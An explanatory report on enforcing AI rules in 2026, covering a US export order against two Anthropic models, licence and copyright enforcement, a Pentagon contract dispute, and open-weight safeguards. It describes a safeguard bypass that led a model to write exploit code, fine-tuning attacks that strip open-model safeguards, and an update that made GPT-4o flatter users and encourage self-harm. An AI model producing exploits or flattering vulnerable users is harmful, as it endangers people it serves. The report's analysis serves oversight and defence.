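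None of these figures include the harmful use that the provider missed. Only the provider has the conversations needed to look for it, and even the provider can't easily find it by reading a random sample. In the example with 100 million conversations a day, the two checks miss about 14.5 harmful ones, so reviewers would have to read nearly seven million conversations that the system had passed to expect to find one.

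Better methods start from a known case. When a provider discovers a new kind of abuse, it can search its old records for similar activity and count how much it missed. If a large share of investigations began with outside tips, that would also point to weak detection, as it does with chip smuggling. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that its investigation of a gang in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp, though one such case proves little.

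An outside auditor could measure part of the gap by secretly sending the provider a set of harmful test conversations. If the filter caught 190 out of 200, that would support the 95% in the example. The auditor would also need tests that spread one project over many requests and accounts, since a provider might do very well on single conversations and still miss most projects split up this way. The result would apply only to the kinds of misuse the auditor had thought of, but it would be the first figure for missed cases that didn't come from the company.

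## A test case: the US order of June 2026 against two released models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models it had just released. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of trusted partners in defensive security work. The order overrode Anthropic's own decisions about who could use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

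### Eighteen days in June

Both models came out on Tuesday 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let officials examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the executive order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, and that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model.

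Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a weakness in Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique,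 which had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Press reports also suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick gave no details of the danger. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that the company was threatened with prosecution if it did not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed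 available.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

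By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the new filter alone can hardly explain why the order was necessary on 12 June but not on 30 June. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on standards and future releases, so officials may have used the order partly as leverage.

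### An "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department normally uses for chips. In such a letter, the department's export control bureau, BIS, privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular means of restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that no such review took place in this case.

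The letter cited two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the second provision odd, because the order applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military intelligence services would do with the models.

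The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a rule shuts most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers may have become citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that the rule could still exclude some of the people a company needs to repair the weakness.

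### Is using a hosted model an export?

The answer depends partly on what the government claims to control. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but if a model is hosted, controlling its weights would affect only employees who work with them directly.

The model's answers are a second possibility. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. A separate article in Just Security gives the example of a user who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. But most answers contain no such information, so Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. The order also named the models without specifying any dangerous category of answer.

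The remaining issue is access. The government can argue that export law has long covered intangible technology, and that it is safer to stop a possible leak first and settle the technical argument afterwards. Loveless, an export lawyer, finds this case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The risk of distillation strengthens it, since someone can distill a model with only access to it.

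In reply, the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as a deemed export. The comparison is useful, though the campaigns against Claude have shown that distillation is a real risk. But that risk comes from huge numbers of requests, so it justifies limiting bulk use more than it justifies forbidding a Canadian lawyer to ask one question.

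BIS's past advisory opinions also count against the broad reading. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that those opinions were still on BIS's website in June. It adds that the pending Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. This is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to remove doubt. Still, the objections look stronger than the government's case for controlling every use of a hosted model.

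No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again.

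### The order and the five steps of enforcement

Anthropic knew it could not give any foreign person access to the models without a licence, but neither it nor any other developer knew what kind of weakness would lead to such an order. Hoefer distinguishes two possible standards. Under the first, the government acts only if a model helps an attacker substantially more than other available tools do. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough, even if competing models have it too.

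The choice of standard would probably have decided this case. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that it asked to demonstrate the exploit could do so. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order failed the first standard. The second standard has advantages, since officials can't recall a capability after it has spread, and they don't have to compare each model with every other tool. But to apply it consistently, the government would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well.

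How far a user gets past the safeguards also matters. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that it is more likely to stop the harmful ones. It says the Amazon technique only got through to requests in this probably harmless group. A rule that punished every successful bypass would be hardest on cautious developers, because their filters block more harmless requests that a tester could unblock.

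Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria, and is developing the idea with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two. Officials could use such a scale to publish a threshold for action, but they would need to check the scores independently, since a developer's own estimate could determine whether its product stays on sale.

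Officials could easily check whether Anthropic had obeyed, because anyone with an account could try the models and find them unavailable. Finding the original weakness took skilled testers, who worked for another company. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments, but the government has not published the assessment behind this order.

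**Attributing it.** The government had to deal with only one known company, which was under American jurisdiction and controlled the servers. Anthropic had a much harder time identifying its users. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* explains that a ban by location is easier to apply because a network address can suggest which country someone is in. But the address doesn't show whether a user in Texas is a citizen, a permanent resident or a visiting engineer. Many requests also come from other companies' software, without anyone logging in to Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that a foreign employee might be using a controlled model through a sales platform or a programming tool.

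Even a good identity check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If 50 million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5 and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, 50,000 people would have had unlicensed access. Anthropic faced criminal penalties for violations, so a total shutdown was its safest choice. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

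The letter of 26 June gave access to listed organisations, including their foreign staff, so Anthropic no longer had to establish each person's nationality. This let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, come back before Fable 5, because a few approved customers are much easier to supervise than the general public.

The government did not have to prove anything before the order took effect. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the restriction and an explanation of whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Secrecy may be reasonable while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but without evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was an emergency measure or a reprisal. The Pentagon had declared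 Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

**Imposing the penalty.** The order took effect within hours, whereas a fine can take years of litigation. It also harmed people outside the dispute, including American users it did not cover. CEPA, a think tank, argues that a measure meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic already sent blocked requests to a weaker model, so a narrower remedy would have been to ask it to do this with every security-related request until it had repaired the filter.

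### If the weights had been public

The order worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and could switch them off. If Anthropic had instead published the weights on 9 June, people in many countries could have had complete copies by the evening of 12 June. Weights that took up a terabyte, like those of the largest open models, would take about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits a second.

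The Commerce Department could still have told Anthropic and American hosting sites to remove the files, and told American cloud companies to stop serving the model to foreigners. It could not have recalled the copies or installed the improved filter on them. The distinction between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have disappeared as soon as someone removed the safeguards.

The law would have been less help too. Export regulations exempt published software, and the Biden administration's short-lived controls on model weights excluded open-weight models because, as Reddie explains, nobody can contain their distribution after publication. The same limit applied to Kimi K2.7. If it could do everything in the Amazon report, as Anthropic found, an attacker could have kept using it throughout the 18 days.

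### What customers, allies and rivals did next

Customers learned that they could lose a model without warning. Greenberg Traurig advised them to list every system that might call a restricted model, check which foreign employees could use it and prepare a substitute. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. It could use that data to apply a similar order more selectively, though its users would have to reveal more about themselves.

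Competitors abroad quickly used the shutdown in their marketing. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as available across borders. Sakana, a Japanese company, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but GLM-5.2 itself would have been in development before the order. They also cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models to about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of that growth may have come from price and quality, so it is weak evidence for the effect of an 18-day ban. The damage to trust is harder to measure. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and even Palantir, an American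 defence contractor, advised customers to consider open-weight models to depend less on others.

At the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the arrangement a short-term step and, according to Axios, said the government's reviews were not sustainable. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and quick reports of serious bypasses.

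These arrangements are formally voluntary, but developers now have reason to fear the consequences of not taking part. Kessler told the House committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the procedure in the executive order. He also said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. Neither the June order nor Lutnick's withdrawal set a general standard that the next developer could follow.

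Several critics therefore want legislation. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, calls on Congress to act, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* favours a statute because a later administration can easily undo executive measures. Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the letter of 18 June, has co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, but it addresses a different danger. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner article opposing the bill, explains that it would require companies to be able to shut down an AI system that has escaped their control. Anthropic could already shut its models down, but in June there was no public rule on when the government may make a company do so, what evidence the government must produce, or how the company can get the decision reversed.

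## Enforcing terms of use and licences

The Commerce Department could threaten Anthropic with prosecution, but a company that wants to restrict what others do with its model has to rely mostly on private law. Users of a hosted model accept a contract when they open an account, and the provider can close the account or sue if they break its terms. Downloaded weights usually come with a copyright licence instead, which permits copying on certain conditions. Anyone who breaks those conditions may be infringing the copyright.

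The difference matters because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work, including someone who got it from a friend and never saw the licence. Software developers have long enforced open-source licences this way, and an American appeals court upheld the practice in 2008. This approach works for AI models only if someone owns a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that probably nobody owns one.

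### What a developer would have to prove

| Element | Hosted model, under a contract | Downloaded weights, under a copyright licence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The user accepted the terms, though a reseller's customer may not have | Unnecessary if the developer owns a copyright |
| Breach | The provider's records of requests and answers | Outside evidence, such as a published image that investigators can trace to the model |
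| Identity | Account, payment and network data, which may be false | Often no more than a pseudonym |
| Damage | The developer's own loss | The developer's loss and the infringer's profits, or a sum within limits set by law |

Damages are a weak remedy for developers, because misuse mostly hurts other people. If a student makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, the classmate suffers, while the developer loses little that a court could measure in money. Distillation does hurt the developer, but the developer would have to estimate how many sales it lost to the imitator. American copyright law lets an owner who registered the work in time claim a sum set by the court instead of proving its losses. The maximum is $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which is very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent training some models. A court order to stop would be more useful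 to the developer, at least against a company it can locate.

Even a valid copyright might not support every clause in a licence. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are ordinary promises. Only a breach of a condition counts as infringement, and the condition has to be connected to the rights that copyright protects. A court might well treat a ban on using the model to give medical advice as a covenant, since giving advice isn't a form of copying. The developer would then have to sue for breach of contract, which requires that the user agreed to the licence.

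### Whether anyone owns the weights

The case against relying on copyright is simplest for a model's outputs. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. In guidance from March 2023, it compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user specifies what the picture should show but the model determines how it is shown. If anyone owns the copyright in an output, it is probably a user who edited it heavily or wrote an unusually creative prompt. Most developers don't claim the outputs. OpenAI's terms transferred any rights in them to the user, but forbade the user to build competing models with them.

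Henderson and Lemley make two arguments against copyright in model weights. First, a training program sets the billions of numbers automatically. The developer's staff choose the data and the method, but they don't write the numbers. Second, the weights are functional. They are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and American law excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright.

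A developer could reply that the same is true of ordinary software in the form a computer runs. A court held in 1983 that copying such code is infringement even though people can't easily read it, and downloading a model copies it just as completely. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler only translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That is convincing for the individual weights, but less so for the model as a whole. Developers deliberately shape how a model behaves, and researchers have trained models to take particular political viewpoints. Henderson and Lemley consider this control at least as abstract as a prompt. A judge might still decide that months of choices about data and training amount to more authorship than writing a prompt.

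A developer could also claim that the weights are a compressed form of the training data, and that it owns the data as a collection. American law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and taking everything available on the internet doesn't qualify. Careful filtering might, but it would be hard to show that the weights still contain the filtered collection. A developer could train a model to memorise text the company had written and claim copyright in that part of the model. But this would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the grounds that the models contain copies of their work.

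In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed part of their argument about outputs when it ruled that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The case concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole creator. The court did not settle how much a person has to contribute, and the case did not concern model weights.

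### What remains without copyright

Without copyright, the developer has only its contracts, which don't bind people who get the model or its outputs from someone else. A user can post a chatbot's answers online, and a rival that never agreed to the terms can collect them and train on them. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown requests to the code-hosting site GitHub over unofficial copies of its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

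Even users who agreed to the terms may have a defence. In the United States, contracts come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides some state claims. Courts in some parts of the country therefore refuse to enforce a promise not to copy material that copyright law lets anyone copy. Clauses that forbid using a model's answers to train a competing model are most at risk. Those clauses may also conflict with competition law. A promise not to commit fraud has little to do with copying, so it should be easier to enforce.

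Legislation can make a licence enforceable where copyright may not. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain AI developers to put hidden markers in generated content and to make their licensees keep this function. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley cite the law as an example of too much faith in licences. But the law also orders the licensee to stop using the system once the licence is revoked. That duty doesn't depend on who owns the weights, though the developer still has to discover the violation.

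Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. A San Francisco case shows how this can work. The licences of open image models almost all forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, yet no developer had sued the many users who made them. In August 2024 the city attorney sued companies behind websites that offered such images, under California's law on unfair business practices. He did not need a copyright, an agreement with the defendants or proof that a developer had lost money.

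### What developers forbid

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the fullest comparison of use policies. It covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024, 12 of which had open weights for their main model, and sorts the bans into 127 categories. Anthropic listed the most, with 69. OpenAI had 46, Meta had 44, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six.

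| Banned content | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Harm to children | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |

Klyman infers from the high count for misinformation that some developers worry more about politics and reputation than about harm or legal liability. The counts support this less than they appear to, because he counted only explicit mentions. All 30 policies also forbid illegal content, so a policy that doesn't name child abuse still covers it.

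Open-weight developers banned slightly more categories on average than other developers (24.5 against 20), although they have less power to enforce a ban. One possible explanation is that many of them reuse standard licences with long lists of bans. Another is that a ban has little downside for a developer if nobody expects them to enforce it.

Differences between developers' policies cause practical trouble for companies that offer several developers' models. Amazon's cloud service sold models from seven developers. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories, and differed from each on at least 51. To enforce them all, Amazon would have to run separate checks for each policy or apply the strictest rule in every category to all the models. Klyman found little evidence that such intermediaries enforced developers' policies.

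Developers also use their terms to shape the market. Twenty-two of the 30 policies forbade training other models on the outputs or building a competing service. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped this ban for Llama 3.1, perhaps to gain market share, and required developers of derived models to start the models' names with "Llama". Alibaba listed no forbidden uses for one of its models, but restricted its use by firms with more than 100 million users.

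### Why companies comply anyway

In 2024 it was hard to tell whether anyone was enforcing these policies. Of 14 developers that answered a transparency survey, ten gave some general information about enforcement, but only eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google said it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. Henderson and Lemley found that models freely gave legal, medical and financial advice that their developers' terms restricted. Some developers have since become more open. Anthropic, for example, has published totals of bans and appeals. The developer of an open-weight model may have no such figures to publish, because it can't see who runs the model.

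Klyman nevertheless expects companies to comply with the licences of open-weight models, because violating them would create legal risk. A large company has assets to lose and a legal department whose job is to avoid such risks. Klyman also suggests that some developers release models without a use policy because cautious corporate lawyers might advise clients against a model that has one. If so, the terms affect decisions even though hardly anyone sues over them.

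Terms of use and licences are useful against a business that might otherwise slip into a forbidden use, such as an insurer letting a chatbot give medical advice without a doctor's review. They do little to deter a fraudster, who already risks prison. They can also shift responsibility onto people who can't bear it. Meta's Llama licences make users cover the company's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Klyman points out that a ban on content about self-harm may be reasonable when applied to someone who wants to spread it, but not to a vulnerable person asking for help.

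For hosted models, the terms of use give the provider grounds to cut off a user without going to court. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI cited its usage policies when it banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Publishing the rules makes it easier for the provider to defend such a decision to the customer and for outsiders to criticise it.

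### The effect on honest research

Researchers who test safeguards often have to ask for what the terms forbid. In a study that Klyman cites, none of seven major developers fully exempted research from its policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to punish good-faith work. While researchers were investigating whether image models reproduced protected works, the image company Midjourney warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Midjourney removed the sentence after the researchers complained.

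A threat like this can work even if the company would lose in court, because a university researcher may not be able to afford a lawyer and losing an account could end a project. Criminals can open another account or use an open-weight model. Terms that are rarely litigated may therefore deter some researchers who would expose weak safeguards, while barely affecting the people who exploit them. A clear exemption for testing, with a duty to report findings, would remove much of this harm and weaken enforcement only slightly.

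Other legitimate users can run into the same problem. Meta's Llama 2 policy banned risky uses related to operating heavy machinery but did not define "heavy machinery", so a company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have broken it. Bans on drug-related content can hinder charities that help addicts use drugs more safely. A developer can choose not to enforce its terms in such cases, but a careful organisation may not want to depend on that.

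### When the customer is the state

A powerful customer can try to have the restrictions removed. In 2026 this led to a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's requests, and couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was in use. It would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or someone involved.

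In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

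Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk in early March.

The government argued that a private supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. A Pentagon memorandum claimed that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of a war, had demanded a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. The official who wrote it later explained that the claim about approvals referred to a meeting where Anthropic offered to consider exceptions, which the Pentagon would have had to request by phone in real time. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the government by stressing the uncertainty created when a critical supplier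 reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable argument for buying from another supplier, but it doesn't justify a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no basis for treating it as a potential saboteur. The evidence included an email about the contract talks, sent the day after the formal designation, in which the memorandum's author told Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin also confirmed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

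On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under the other law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. This fear makes more sense for future models than for those already installed, which Anthropic can't change. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but at a hearing in May the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable such models are. One called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

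The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

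The lawsuits are about how the government may punish a supplier for insisting on its terms, so they don't establish whether Anthropic could have enforced those terms against the Pentagon. The dispute shows that a large institution can take a contractual limit seriously even when the supplier has no way to check compliance. The Pentagon could have broken the two rules with little risk that Anthropic would notice, but it tried hard to have them removed. Anthropic's leverage was that it could refuse to sign and withhold future models. This leverage works only while the customer has no good alternative, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

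## Policing models whose weights anyone can download

A customer who dislikes a provider's terms can look for an open-weight model that does the same job. Its licence may forbid much the same uses, but the developer can't see who breaks it. Enforcement therefore depends on what the developer does before publishing the weights and, after that, on the companies and authorities that deal with users.

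### What the developer gives up

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models, flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone install it or delete the old one.

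OpenAI also has no log of what people ask a downloaded model, and no account to close if they misuse it. Any filter that comes with the weights runs on the user's own machine, where the user can switch it off. People with a copy can also remove the safeguards trained into the model, at little cost. Most of them don't need the skill to do this themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a professional team can publish an altered version for ordinary users to download. One of the two organisations behind this November 2026 framework is Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, so the framework is not the work of opponents of open release.

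Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading hosted ones on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. The statement had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months. The gap has probably narrowed, though the two estimates may be based on different tests.

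If open-weight models lag by 3 to 12 months, an equal of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would appear between September 2026 and June 2027. Kimi K2.7's results in Anthropic's repeat of the Amazon tests suggest that there may be no lag on some tasks. In August, Z.AI thought its GLM-5.3 risky enough to let selected security partners examine it before the company published the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

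The most durable defence so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. A quick check picked out suspicious documents, and a slower one examined them. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

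O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data, then simulated an attack by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after the initial training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. Those later methods tend to suppress knowledge that the weights still contain, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

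The improvement is large, but the remaining obstacle is small in absolute terms. The biggest attack in the experiment took 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula 6ND, which one H100 could perform in about nine hours. An attacker might spend more effort collecting suitable text than training the model, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier collecting the text would be.

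Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. A model trained without information on biological threats could still answer questions about them when testers gave it a scientific paper or textbook containing the answer. Human experts search the literature better than novices, so a filtered model may also search less well than an unfiltered one, but nobody has tested this directly in large models.

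Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of science, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as abusive language. In computer security, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so a filter that made a model useless to attackers might also make it useless to defenders. One attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect, which suggests that success depends heavily on the details. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

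Researchers also do not know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. Some open models now have a trillion parameters, about 145 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers accept that the model will learn dangerous things and try to make its safeguards resist later changes. In one approach, the developer imitates an attacker during training and keeps adjusting the weights until the imitation attack stops working. Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack the same models. One reason is that the inventors usually train against a narrow range of attacks, and outsiders try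 others.

Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls this work promising but so far hard to make robust. Regulators should therefore give little weight to resistance figures that come only from the developer. Another idea is to concentrate selected abilities in separate parts of the model during training and leave those parts out of the published version, but researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

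Since the safeguards may not survive, a developer has to judge a model by what it could do without them. Ordinary safety tests question the model as it stands, so they give only a lower bound on the harm an altered version might do. A better test is to fine-tune a copy for harmful work and measure the result. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other open and hosted models to estimate how much risk the release would add. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

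No agreed version of this test exists yet. A model may hold up against one kind of alteration and fail against another, and trying them all would take too much computation. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size. A test on a small version could therefore make the large one look safer than it is.

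Releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public, but when developers compare each new model only with existing ones, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved. If each new model is 10% more useful to an attacker than the last public one, and every developer accepts that increase, the eighth release will be more than twice as useful to the attacker as the model that preceded the first (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Developers can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point.

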